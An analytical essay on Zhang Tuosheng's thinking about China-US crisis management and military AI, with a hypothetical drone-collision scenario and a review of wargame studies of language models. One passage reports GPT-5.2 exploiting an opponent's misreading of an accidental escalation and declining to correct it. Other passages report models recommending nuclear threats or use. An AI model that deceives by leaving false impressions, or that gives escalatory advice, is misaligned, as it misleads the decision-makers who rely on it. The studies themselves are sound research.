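# Zhang Tuosheng on military AI and the risk of unintended escalation between China and the United States

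## Zhang Tuosheng and the crises he argues from

Zhang Tuosheng is a Chinese scholar of international security and a former military academic. He has spent much of his career studying how China and the United States can keep a collision at sea or in the air, or a quarrel over Taiwan, from growing into a war that neither government wants. He says little about artificial intelligence in that work, mentioning it only in passing as one of the fields where a crisis is becoming more likely. He bases that warning on older reasoning drawn from real crises, most of which took place between 1995 and 2023.

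According to his official biography, *ZHANG Tuosheng* (2020), published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, Zhang lectured at a People's Liberation Army (PLA) college after 1979, did research at the PLA's National Defense University and served as deputy defence attaché in London. He has a master's degree from the Communist Party's Central Party School, in modern Chinese history according to the Asan Institute's *Asan Beijing Forum*. From 1992 to 2021 he worked at the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), where he ran the research department and the centre for foreign policy studies and later chaired the academic committee. He is now principal researcher at the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, and sits on CISS's academic committee.

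CFISS has ties to the PLA, according to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials. CFISS also led the Chinese side in crisis simulations and dialogues with American scholars for more than 15 years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command paid for these simulations and dialogues.

It is uncertain how widely Zhang's views are accepted inside the Chinese government. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow comment on translations of two of his articles, and two of the three have doubts. Sungmin Cho asks whether Chinese leaders would follow the advice of civilian academics at all. Joel Wuthnow questions whether top PLA officers share the outlook of a civilian scholar. Zhang taught at a military college and served as an attaché, so "civilian" understates his military background, but that background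 does not show that PLA commanders agree with him.

### What he means by crisis management

In *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, Zhang (2011) defines a military security crisis by three features: a threat to a country's core or major interests, time pressure, and a serious danger of fighting. Crisis management means defending those interests while keeping the crisis from escalating. It usually leaves the underlying dispute unresolved and aims only to avoid the worst outcome.

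Swaine describes crisis management in nearly the same way in *Understanding the Historical Record*, the introduction to a 2006 book he edited with Zhang. Zhang has since put more weight on prevention, arguing in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (2025) that crisis management covers both crisis prevention and escalation control, and that prevention is more important.

Escalation is unintended when an accident, a misread signal or a miscalculation raises the level of conflict without either government choosing it. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (2025), a United States Institute of Peace study with American and Chinese contributors, warns that misread signals over Taiwan could lead to a conflict that neither government intended.

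Hotlines and confidence-building measures are standard tools governments use against unintended escalation. A hotline is a direct line between heads of state, defence departments or foreign ministries, for use before and during a crisis. China and the United States announced a presidential line in April 1998 and agreed on a defence telephone link in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice that lowers the chance of misreading, such as giving notice of major military activities or following common rules when ships and aircraft meet. The two defence ministries signed memorandums on both of these practices in 2014.

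Track II dialogue brings together scholars and former officials, who can talk without committing their governments. When serving officials join, people often call it Track 1.5. In October 2025 the Grandview Institution hosted four days of talks in Beijing on safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Serving and former Chinese officials took part, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026).

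Zhang ranks the quasi-crisis, or near crisis, below the full crisis. It is a sudden incident with limited direct consequences that can badly damage diplomatic relations but generally does not lead to war. Swaine sees no realistic probability of military conflict in a near crisis, but Zhang writes in his 2011 study that an accidental shot remains a serious possibility even then, and that the risk rises sharply if a government misjudges what kind of event it is facing.

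### The crises of 1996, 1999 and 2001

The 2011 study begins with the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Zhang counts ten wars and military conflicts that China entered during the Cold War. Chinese leaders chose military confrontation outright in five of them and mixed fighting with attempts to limit it in the other five. He counts none between the end of the Cold War and the time of writing.

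Zhang bases his view of communication on two of the older cases. In 1950, when China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, Chinese leaders repeatedly warned that they might enter the Korean War. American leaders wrongly concluded that China could not do so, and the two armies fought for nearly three years although both governments had wanted to avoid it. In 1965, during the Vietnam War, Chinese leaders said through several channels that they would not start a war with the United States, and that American forces must not cross the 17th parallel into North Vietnam. American leaders understood the message, and the United States never launched a ground war against the North. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since by 1965 the United States had already fought Chinese troops and had good reason to take the warning seriously. Still, Zhang (2016), in *国际危机管理实践中的经验教训* ("Lessons from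 the practice of international crisis management"), put open channels and clear signals first among his lessons, with Korea as the example.

The first major crisis between China and the United States after the Cold War was over Taiwan. In 1995 President Bill Clinton, under pressure from Congress, reversed himself and let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States. China recalled its ambassador, broke off dialogue and held missile tests and exercises that summer, then held more in March 1996 around Taiwan's presidential election. Some of the missiles landed about 56 kilometres off the island's two main commercial ports. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In Zhang's account, both governments wanted to avoid a fight and kept the necessary channels of communication open, and the Americans gained a new understanding of how sensitive the Taiwan issue was.

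Amanda Hsiao, the third commentator on his translated articles, finds that last point revealing. In her reading, Zhang regards 1996 as effective crisis management partly because China made a show of force. He uses the Chinese phrase *dou er bu po*, "fighting without breaking", which means competing hard but stopping short of military conflict. In his usage, crisis management can therefore include raising the pressure as well as calming things down, as long as nobody loses control of it.

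In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Zhang says tension eased after the United States apologised many times and paid compensation. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane near Hainan island. The fighter fell into the sea, and searchers never found its pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, as The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) recounts. The two governments resolved the crisis by dealing with the crew and the aircraft separately.

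Zhang considers the bombing the more serious event and the collision the more complicated and risky one. He wrote the chapter on the collision in the Carnegie Endowment's 2006 book. His main lesson from both is that Chinese leaders with little experience of sudden incidents defended China's position without sacrificing the wider relationship, and that China strengthened its internal crisis coordination afterwards. The Quincy Institute's manual describes a less orderly response, in which differences between institutions such as the foreign ministry and the military affected how China handled both events.

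*Crisis Management and China-U.S. Mutual Trust* (Zhang, 2015) also lists failings: each side understood too little of how the other makes decisions, both had done too little to prevent crises, communication channels were inadequate in the early stages, and the media had hindered crisis management.

### The argument of 2021

None of the crises of 1996, 1999 and 2001 led to direct hostilities, as the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo also noted in a 2008 study for USIP. In his 2021 article on crisis management among China, the United States and Japan, Zhang discusses why the next crisis might lead to direct hostilities.

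Zhang writes that military friction carries the greatest risk, above all in the Taiwan Strait and then in the South China Sea, although trade and technology disputes attract the most attention. In 2011, when relations across the strait were improving, he judged that the odds of another Taiwan crisis had dropped significantly, but in 2021 he called the situation there the most dangerous since the Cold War. PLA aircraft and ships were circling the island and American warships were routinely passing through the strait, so a misjudgement could start a clash. He sees a still bigger risk in a deliberate war, which he says China would be forced into if Taiwan or its foreign backers openly crossed the line set in China's Anti-Secession Law. Such a war would not be unintended escalation, and a hotline would do little about it.

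Zhang argues that the crises of 1996, 1999 and 2001 eased fairly quickly because the relationship between China and the United States then rested mainly on contact and cooperation, and both governments put its overall health first. After 2012 the main worry was that North Korea, or China's maritime disputes with Japan and the Philippines, might draw the two powers into a crisis. By 2021 the relationship had gone from mostly cooperative to mostly competitive, so a crisis set off by military friction would be much harder to contain. A single military conflict could push the two countries into what he calls a "new cold war".

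Communication between the two countries had meanwhile declined. Zhang lists about a dozen official security and defence dialogues that they had built up since the late 1990s and that peaked under President Barack Obama. Most had stalled by 2019, and the pandemic stopped the rest in 2020. He describes a vicious circle in which a lack of communication worsens relations, and worse relations make it harder to resume talks. Even Track II meetings were becoming rarer.

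His comparison with Japan suggests that a hotline is of little use to governments that don't think of using it. He compares how alert leaders are to the danger of escalation, what mechanisms they have built, and how regularly officials talk. He puts the United States ahead of both China and Japan on alertness because of its long confrontation with the Soviet Union. China and the United States had hotlines, a maritime consultation agreement from 1998, the 2014 memorandums and two later annexes on crisis notification and air encounters. China and Japan had only a government hotline and a sea-and-air liaison mechanism that took ten years to negotiate. When crises broke out in 2010 and 2012 over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, neither government used the hotline, and the second crisis nearly led to a military clash.

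The 2021 argument is weakest in its claim that goodwill ended the earlier crises. The Taiwan crisis fits this claim poorly because it lasted most of a year, from the first missile tests in the summer of 1995 to the last exercises in March 1996. The embassy bombing and the collision fit better, but Zhang's own 2011 definitions provide another explanation. Both were single events with limited consequences, the kind he says generally do not lead to war. If that is why they ended peacefully, a similar accident today might end peacefully too, however bad relations are.

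### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

On August 2–3, 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Shattuck notes in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (2026) that it was the highest-level visit by an American politician since 1997. Zhang (2024), in *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management*, writes that the visit prompted a crisis and "led to the suspension of all communication". Wuthnow specifies that, on the military side, the Chinese government suspended the maritime consultations, the annual defence policy talks and a proposed dialogue between theater commanders.

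The following February, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American officials called it a spy balloon, while the Chinese government said it was a weather balloon that had strayed off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing, and the US military shot the balloon down on February 4, as Radio Free Asia reported in *Balloon episode shows US-China crisis management weakness*. The regular military dialogues, cut off the previous summer, had not resumed. Zhang mentions the balloon in half a sentence and draws no separate lesson from it, but the sequence closely resembles the pattern he described in 2021, in which one crisis removes the channels both sides need for the next.

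Zhang does draw a lesson from Pelosi's visit. In 2025 he called it "a vivid example" of the American habit of creating a crisis first and then demanding crisis management. Swaine told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?*, that crisis management had been derailed "most recently by the Chinese". Zhang, who ranks prevention first, is faulting the visit itself, while Swaine is referring to the cancelled meetings. An analysis from ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, supports part of each complaint, since it concludes that neither country had put the lessons of 1996, 1999 and 2001 into practice.

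High-level contacts did not resume until May 2023, nine months after the visit. The two presidents met in San Francisco that November, and military talks restarted over the following months. Zhang reported in August 2024 that the risks from encounters between ships and aircraft had been falling since January. He also said that a large Chinese exercise after the inauguration of Taiwan's new president, Lai Ching-te, had not caused a new crisis with the United States. Both observations are at least consistent with his view that talking helps.

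By December 2025 Zhang was more pessimistic. He wrote that dangerous encounters were increasing again and that air and sea incidents, which used to produce political and military crises, "may well trigger a direct military conflict". In 2015 he had said that maritime emergencies are usually near crises, which do not cause military conflict unless someone badly misjudges. He gives no figures for the encounters in either year, so his more pessimistic view depends on his reading of the relationship and on whether goodwill really kept the earlier incidents small.

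## What Zhang has written about military AI

Zhang mentions AI in five texts published between 2021 and January 2025, in passages that together would fit on half a page. Two later articles, from April and December 2025, don't mention it. He warns that China and the United States could race to build AI weapons, and that an emergency involving AI could start a crisis or break out during one. He doesn't describe how either would happen.

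### An arms race in AI weapons

The earliest passage on military AI is in Zhang's *Strengthening crisis management, the most urgent task* (2021), the article in which he warned of a "new cold war". Springer published the English version. The Chinese version is in a journal issue dated to the second half of 2020, and its footnotes cite web pages he consulted that September and October, so he wrote most of it about two years before the release of ChatGPT.

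After discussing Taiwan and the South China Sea at length, Zhang lists many other risks, including a complete collapse of nuclear talks between the United States and North Korea, American missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and low-yield nuclear weapons in East Asia, incidents in space and cyberspace, and a maritime incident between China and Japan. Near the end of the list, he includes an arms race between China and the United States in non-nuclear strategic weapons, AI weapons and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

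The translation published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington reads "there is an arms race", which implies that the race had already begun. Zhang's Chinese phrase, *chuxian junbei jingsai*, is less definite. It means that an arms race appears or emerges, and Chinese verbs have no tense. He describes the whole list as "actual and potential risks", and other items on it include both kinds. In his footnotes he reports that the US Navy had already put a low-yield warhead on its submarines, but that the American defence secretary had only spoken in favour of sending intermediate-range missiles to Asia. Zhang doesn't say whether he thought an AI arms race was under way or only possible.

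Zhang explains the danger in space and cyberspace more fully than the danger from AI weapons. In another footnote, he writes that friction and suspicion are growing in both fields, and that American experts have proposed nuclear retaliation for a major attack on American cyber or space assets. This shows one way a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. He includes no footnote on AI weapons and does not describe how they could lead to nuclear war.

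His recommendations that year do not mention AI either. He wanted crisis management to focus on the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea, the Korean Peninsula and cyberspace, and in the longer run also on the East China Sea and outer space. He suggested that talks on strategic stability cover nuclear strategy, cyber and space security, missile defence and new conventional strategic weapons. The last category might include some AI weapons, but he had listed AI weapons separately from non-nuclear strategic weapons in his list of risks.

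He also left AI out of his list of subjects discussed in unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American think tanks, though he said these dialogues covered almost every aspect of the security relationship. Yet CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had been running a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019.

### AI as a subject for nuclear talks

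Zhang included AI in a January 2024 proposal for talks between the Chinese and American governments, *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* (Zhang 2024). He argues that conditions are becoming right for an official nuclear dialogue and that the two countries must avoid a nuclear arms race. The dialogue's main goal, in his view, should be strategic stability, in which neither nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. He bases stability between China and the United States on mutual vulnerability, in which each side accepts that the other could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, even though the American arsenal is much larger.

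He then argues that changes in world politics and in science and technology should give strategic stability "broader and deeper connotations". He therefore thinks the two governments should discuss cybersecurity, space security, the weaponization of AI, missile defence and long-range conventional precision weapons alongside their nuclear forces.

Missile defence and precision weapons could clearly weaken mutual vulnerability. American defences could shoot down missiles that China fired in retaliation, and accurate conventional missiles could destroy Chinese launchers before they fired. If Chinese leaders feared either outcome, they would have a reason to build more missiles. Zhang presumably includes AI because he thinks it could upset the balance too, but he doesn't say how. He also doesn't define "weaponization", which is a vaguer term than "AI weapons" and could cover software in a headquarters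 as well as a drone that picks its own targets.

*China's Strategic Choices in a Changing World* (Zhang, May 2024) lists "ethical concerns regarding the weaponization of artificial intelligence", along with the digital divide and cyber, information and space warfare, as problems that rapid advances in information technology have made prominent. Zhang blames governments and international institutions for failing to keep up with the changes, and says that China is ready to help write new rules.

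The article mainly defends China's role in the international order. Zhang doesn't say what the ethical concerns are or connect them with a crisis between China and the United States. Someone who objects to letting a machine decide whom to kill would object even if the machine never malfunctioned, so this passage adds little to his argument about escalation.

### An AI crisis, alone or inside a larger one

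Zhang's fullest statement on AI is in his August 2024 article on the challenges of crisis management. He first names four major crisis risks: Korea and Taiwan, which have been on his list since the end of the Cold War, and the East and South China Seas, which have been on it since the start of this century. He then writes that emergencies or crises in the air and at sea, in outer space, in cyberspace and in AI are becoming more likely by the day. He attributes this to stronger American military containment of China and the rapid development of high technology. He says such a crisis may occur alone or as part of one of the four major ones.

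Unintended escalation is a different danger from an arms race. An arms race builds up over years as each government deliberately buys weapons, partly because the other is buying them, while an incident can take minutes and perhaps neither government wanted it. Governments can slow a race by agreeing on limits or by telling each other what they are building. A hotline would do little to stop a race, but in an incident governments need one that someone will answer, along with rules that ships and aircraft already follow. Zhang comes close to connecting the two dangers when he names rapid technological development as one reason crises are more likely, but he doesn't say that a race in AI weapons would produce more accidents.

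He gives no example of an AI crisis of either kind, but his older cases help show why it matters whether one occurs alone. The 2001 collision near Hainan happened outside any larger military confrontation, so the crisis ended once the two governments settled what to do about the crew and the aircraft. If the same collision had happened during the Taiwan crisis of March 1996, commanders on both sides would have had to consider whether it was the first move in an attack, and sending the crew home would not have settled the confrontation over Taiwan.

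The same reasoning applies to an unmanned patrol boat that rams a foreign warship because of a software fault. On an ordinary day, the boat's owner can admit the fault, pay for the damage and keep similar boats in port. In Zhang's terms, that would probably be a near crisis. During a confrontation over Taiwan, core interests are already at stake and time is short, as in a full crisis. The other government has less reason to believe the ramming was an accident and could more easily misjudge what kind of event it was facing, the mistake Zhang warned about in 2011. The channels for explaining the accident may also be closed, as many were after Pelosi's visit.

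Zhang's categories also overlap. The ramming would be both an emergency at sea and an AI emergency, and off Taiwan it would also be part of a Taiwan crisis, so readers cannot tell how much of the growing risk he attributes to AI itself.

Zhang notes in the same article that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI. But he calls the return of military contacts the most important progress for crisis management. When he lists talks that still need to resume or begin, he mentions the joint chiefs, cybersecurity, theatre commands, strategic stability and Korea, but he doesn't ask for talks on military AI.

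The following January, Zhang came closest to saying what AI might do. In *The Way Forward for China*, Zhang (2025) writes that the world faces "serious risks of war in outer space, facilitated by AI", in a field that lacks the necessary international law. He treats AI as contributing to the danger of space war, not as a separate danger. He doesn't explain whether "facilitated" means that AI makes such a war easier to start, easier to fight or harder to avoid. He adds only that without new multilateral rules, faster technological change may create risks that are very hard to predict.

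### Where AI ranks

In August 2024 Zhang ranked Korea and Taiwan above all other crisis risks in both probability and danger. He placed AI below them, in a group of newer areas that also includes space, cyberspace, and encounters in the air and at sea. He did not rank the areas within that group.

The top of his ranking has changed. In 2021 he put Taiwan first and the South China Sea second, and included both Korea and AI weapons in the longer list. In *Asia-Pacific Options and Prospects*, Zhang (2025) argues that diplomacy has helped stabilise the East China Sea, the South China Sea and the China-India border, and that Taiwan and Korea remain unresolved. He urges the major powers to reduce miscalculation and avoid an arms race, but doesn't mention AI weapons or any other specific kind of weapon.

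A low rank for AI doesn't necessarily mean that Zhang thinks it matters little. He traces the Korean and Taiwanese risks to political disputes, blaming the first on American and South Korean hostility towards North Korea and the second on Taiwanese separatism and foreign interference. AI is a technology that the Chinese and American militaries might use while fighting over something else. If an AI system malfunctioned during a Taiwan crisis, Zhang could count the event under Taiwan, and AI would still rank below it. His ranking is therefore a better guide to where a serious crisis is likely to begin than to what might make it worse.

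Zhang again leaves AI out of his proposals of December 2025. For a dialogue on strategic stability, he names nuclear arms control, crisis stability, cybersecurity, space security and nuclear failsafe, meaning safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In January 2024 he had listed the weaponization of AI, missile defence and long-range conventional weapons as topics for nuclear talks, but the later list includes none of them. He gives no reason for the change, though he introduces cybersecurity, space security and nuclear failsafe with "such as", so he may not have meant the later list to be complete.

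### What he leaves unexplained

In these texts Zhang names the danger but does not explain how it would arise. He does not discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He also does not discuss decision-support software, which sorts intelligence or suggests options but leaves decisions to commanders. Nor does he argue that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders no longer had time to think. He does not name any AI weapon or cite any incident in which AI played a part.

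Zhang's long study of crises gives weight to his judgement that AI crises are becoming more likely, but he offers no cases or figures to support it. His distinction between a crisis that occurs alone and one inside a larger confrontation is more useful, because readers can test it to some extent against older crises.

Zhang appears to have published nothing about AI in 2026. Others at CISS have written about it in more detail. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents met in Beijing and agreed to hold government talks on AI. In June CISS published five essays on AI in the two countries, which drew on 14 rounds of the dialogue with Brookings. Qi Haotian wrote about competition and cooperation in military uses of AI. The other four essays cover AI safety, wider cooperation, disinformation and the two countries' different paths towards artificial general intelligence. Zhang wrote none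 of the five, so Qi's views on military AI cannot stand in for views Zhang has not published.

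## How an incident between unmanned aircraft could escalate

Zhang gives no example of an AI crisis, but a Chinese official described a scenario to Gregory Allen, an American analyst who travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and company executives. Allen summed it up as "unintentional escalation related to the use of a drone", as Vincent (2019) reported in *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*. Allen explained that a government may think little of sending out an autonomous drone because nobody is on board to be killed. Another government may shoot it down for the same reason, although the two have never agreed on what either act means.

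Allen also wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, one official expects AI to "lower the threshold of military action", and others fear that misperception will become more likely while countries have no settled norms for using such systems. All of this comes from unnamed officials as reported by Allen, an American, and the published drone scenario has almost no detail.

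The fuller case below is an illustration that comes from neither Zhang nor the official. An American surveillance drone is flying over a part of the South China Sea that China claims, and a Chinese drone closes in to shadow it. Operators on each side have set their drone's mission, but onboard software steers from second to second. The Chinese drone turns too tightly, the two aircraft collide, and both fall into the sea.

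In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. She wrote the framework for the Brookings–CISS dialogue on AI to help China and the United States decide which risks to address first, not to predict events.

### Initiation: what went wrong

Sisson separates technical failures from government decisions. A technical failure may be an error engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify, or a signal distorted by natural causes. A government may disrupt or destroy another country's system on purpose, or its forces may do so by accident or without authority.

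The collision could fit almost any of these descriptions. Autonomy adds two possible explanations. The Chinese drone's software might contain an ordinary bug, or it might have learned a manoeuvre that nobody can explain afterwards. But a solar storm might still have disturbed the Chinese drone's satellite navigation, a Chinese unit might have been jamming the American drone's control link, or a commander might have ordered the ramming.

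An incident between unmanned aircraft would also leave no crew to question. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, the American crew could describe what had happened. Without a crew, investigators would depend on data from the two aircraft, some of it at the bottom of the sea. Sun Chenghao of CISS, replying to Sisson, proposes detailed logs of AI errors, sorted by type and consequence. These logs would help China's engineers find the fault, but American officials would have little reason to trust logs they could not check.

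### Action: who gave the order

Other governments can see what the aircraft does but not what caused it. In this case, American officers see a Chinese drone ram an American one. If a Chinese pilot had been flying, they would ask whether he had been careless or had followed orders. Because the aircraft is a drone, they must also ask whether a person made the decision.

They may not even know that software was steering. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, points out in his reply to Sisson that outsiders can hardly tell a drone with AI from one without it. The Chinese government may have trouble answering too. Sun writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the human does little more than give formal approval. An operator who pressed "accept" a moment before the collision played some part in it but may not have meaningfully chosen it.

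The clearest Chinese statement of this problem comes from Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, not from Zhang. In the center's June essay collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent", and that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack.

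*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) describes AI competition between China and the United States as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. A government in this position might assume the worst about a collision, because an officer who already believes that the other side is preparing to attack is more likely to see the collision as part of the preparation.

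If the Chinese government said that the software had failed, the explanation would not be very convincing without proof, because a government that had ordered the ramming could say the same thing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also notes that it is difficult to signal that an event was an accident when software is involved.

### Effect: what commanders are told

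The direct damage is limited to two aircraft. Nobody is killed or captured, so neither government has to answer to grieving families or negotiate a crew's release. This is a good reason to expect the incident to end quietly, and it would probably count as a near crisis under Zhang's definitions.

However, each wreck contains sensors and software that the other military would like to examine. If both sides send ships to recover the wrecks, the collision will have brought crewed vessels together in disputed waters, where another accident could kill people.

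Meanwhile, commanders are trying to work out what happened. A decision-support system might combine radar tracks, intercepted messages and earlier encounters, and classify the ramming as probably deliberate. That classification might be wrong if the system's data came mostly from past confrontations. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that opaque algorithms and unreliable data can lead people to misjudge a situation.

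Experiments give some reason to doubt that a commander would reject the assessment, although he could. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Horowitz also cites the friendly-fire deaths caused by American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, when crews trusted the system's identification of friend and foe too much.

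The same kind of software could also reduce tensions, for example by detecting that the Chinese drone had been flying erratically for several minutes, which would support the accident explanation. Much depends on whether commanders see the evidence or only the software's conclusion.

### Response: how long leaders have

Sisson warns that responding with AI-enabled systems creates new chances for failure or provocation. Suppose both militaries now send armed drones to protect their recovery ships, and one fires a warning shot. The officers on the other side have to guess whether a person or a program fired it. They have much less time than they had after the collision, because armed aircraft are already within range of their ships.

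Qi thinks AI's effects are still relatively limited at the level of individual weapons, although trouble there can spread. The risk grows at the level of a whole theatre, where AI combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders coordinate strikes by different services. This makes attack and defence more intense. Without effective communication and crisis management, Qi writes, the fighting could outpace human commanders or "seduce" them, and an isolated incident could quickly become a confrontation that is hard to contain.

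After a collision between two drones, leaders could take days to ask for an explanation, as they did in 2001. Local commanders would run short of time first, and leaders would too if local forces kept acting. By the time a Chinese official has explained the collision, American leaders may be asking about a later warning shot. In a confrontation over Taiwan, American leaders might not wait for either explanation.

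They also cannot count on getting one. Bresnick (2024) notes in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* that Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, during the 2023 balloon incident. Qi proposes a channel for establishing whether an AI fault is real or faked, and local or spreading, rather than for settling a crisis. Officials would leave the question of blame until later.

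Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most of them by scholars at PLA institutions or in the defence industry. In almost every article that dealt with escalation, the scholars argued that AI would make it harder to control. They worried about the pace of operations, machines taking decisions, systems whose behaviour nobody could explain, and cyberattacks that spread into wider conflict. Some thought conventional fighting would become more likely to turn nuclear.

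These fears are hard to reconcile with older Chinese military theory, which holds that China can control a crisis and gain from it, because a government that deliberately raises the pressure needs to know that its forces will stop when told to. Bresnick cautions that the articles are not official PLA guidance, and he saw no sign in 2024 that the Chinese government would soon change its approach.

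### What simulated crises show

There is no public record of a crisis like this one, so researchers use simulations. Most recent simulations test large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which militaries are beginning to use for analysis and advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intended actions but did not have to follow through. In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

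Payne also included accidents, which makes his study unusually relevant to the drone case. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. That player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the act. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, and an accident raised it to the maximum.

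After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this misunderstanding as an opportunity rather than correcting it. Officials in a real government might likewise prefer to leave the cause of the drone collision unclear if it made the other side more cautious.

Time limits also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is limited evidence about the effect of speed, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. A deadline meant that defeat was close for a losing player, which is different from having less time to think.

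CSIS and the company Scale AI tested single decisions instead of whole games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

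The gap between 95% and 2% is partly due to different counting methods. Payne counted a game if either player used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and games averaged 11 turns with a deadline and almost 22 without one. Jensen and colleagues counted each answer separately. Payne's players also had to win, while the models in the CSIS test only had to recommend a next step.

A commander may find it more troubling how often the answers changed, since an officer who asked the same question twice could get very different advice. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, its five answers included both a non-nuclear option and a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

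The CSIS results do not support blaming one country's models. Before the May 2026 summit, Jensen and his colleague Yasir Atalan stressed the dangers of Chinese models in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. They cited an earlier test with 66,473 data points, in which China's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, but they also reported that two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so about as often. In a follow-up study of seven models, they wrote, China's DeepSeek had recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time. In the August paper, DeepSeek and the seven other models are all below 2%. Two Chinese models, GLM at 23% and ERNIE at 8%, were the most and least likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and the team does not attribute the differences between models to where their developers are based.

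None of this shows how a real command would behave. The studies tested language models, not the software that steers a drone, and no human officer read the advice and decided whether to take it. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether models are more aggressive than officers. They also left private signals and requests for more information off their list of options, though these are the obvious first steps after a drone collision.

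AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA to suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues agree that humans will probably keep the final decision, but think models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. In the drone case, any such influence would come long before anyone discussed nuclear weapons. The commentary's author also expects AI to make war between humans more likely, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond.

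### Which dangers are well founded

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks it is too early for firm empirical claims about AI and strategic stability. Militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, and researchers can make logical arguments on both sides.

He takes overconfidence most seriously and has the most evidence for it. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. The danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that engineers have not yet made reliable. Experience and training can reduce this danger. Excessive distrust can also do harm, since officers may ignore a system that correctly identifies a false alarm.

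Horowitz is less sure about the effect of speed. If AI makes conventional war faster, governments may fear losing before they can decide what to do, and may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning or let lower-level commanders launch them. But faster detection could also give leaders more time to think, and nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeats.

He is more doubtful that AI will soon let one country find and destroy another's nuclear forces. Mobile launchers can move while an attacker is passing on their location, and tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries. Qi takes this danger more seriously, warning that a weaker nuclear power might feel it had to use its forces or lose them if it doubted they could survive. Horowitz agrees that such doubts matter, and he thinks governments are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI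 if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack.

In the drone case, his assessment gives more reason to worry that the commander will trust a mistaken report than that the incident will quickly escalate to nuclear war.

### Common ground, and how much of it is Zhang's

American and Chinese analysts largely agree about the danger. Xiao and Horowitz expect governments to have trouble recognising a software accident, and Qi and Horowitz worry that commanders will have too little time. The analysts did not reach these views entirely independently. Sisson, Kahl, Sun and Xiao belong to the same Track II dialogue, and Allen found in 2018 that Chinese government reports on AI often cited American think tanks. They disagree about blame. Xiao criticises the United States for treating China only as a rival, while Bresnick faults Chinese officials for not using the channels they have.

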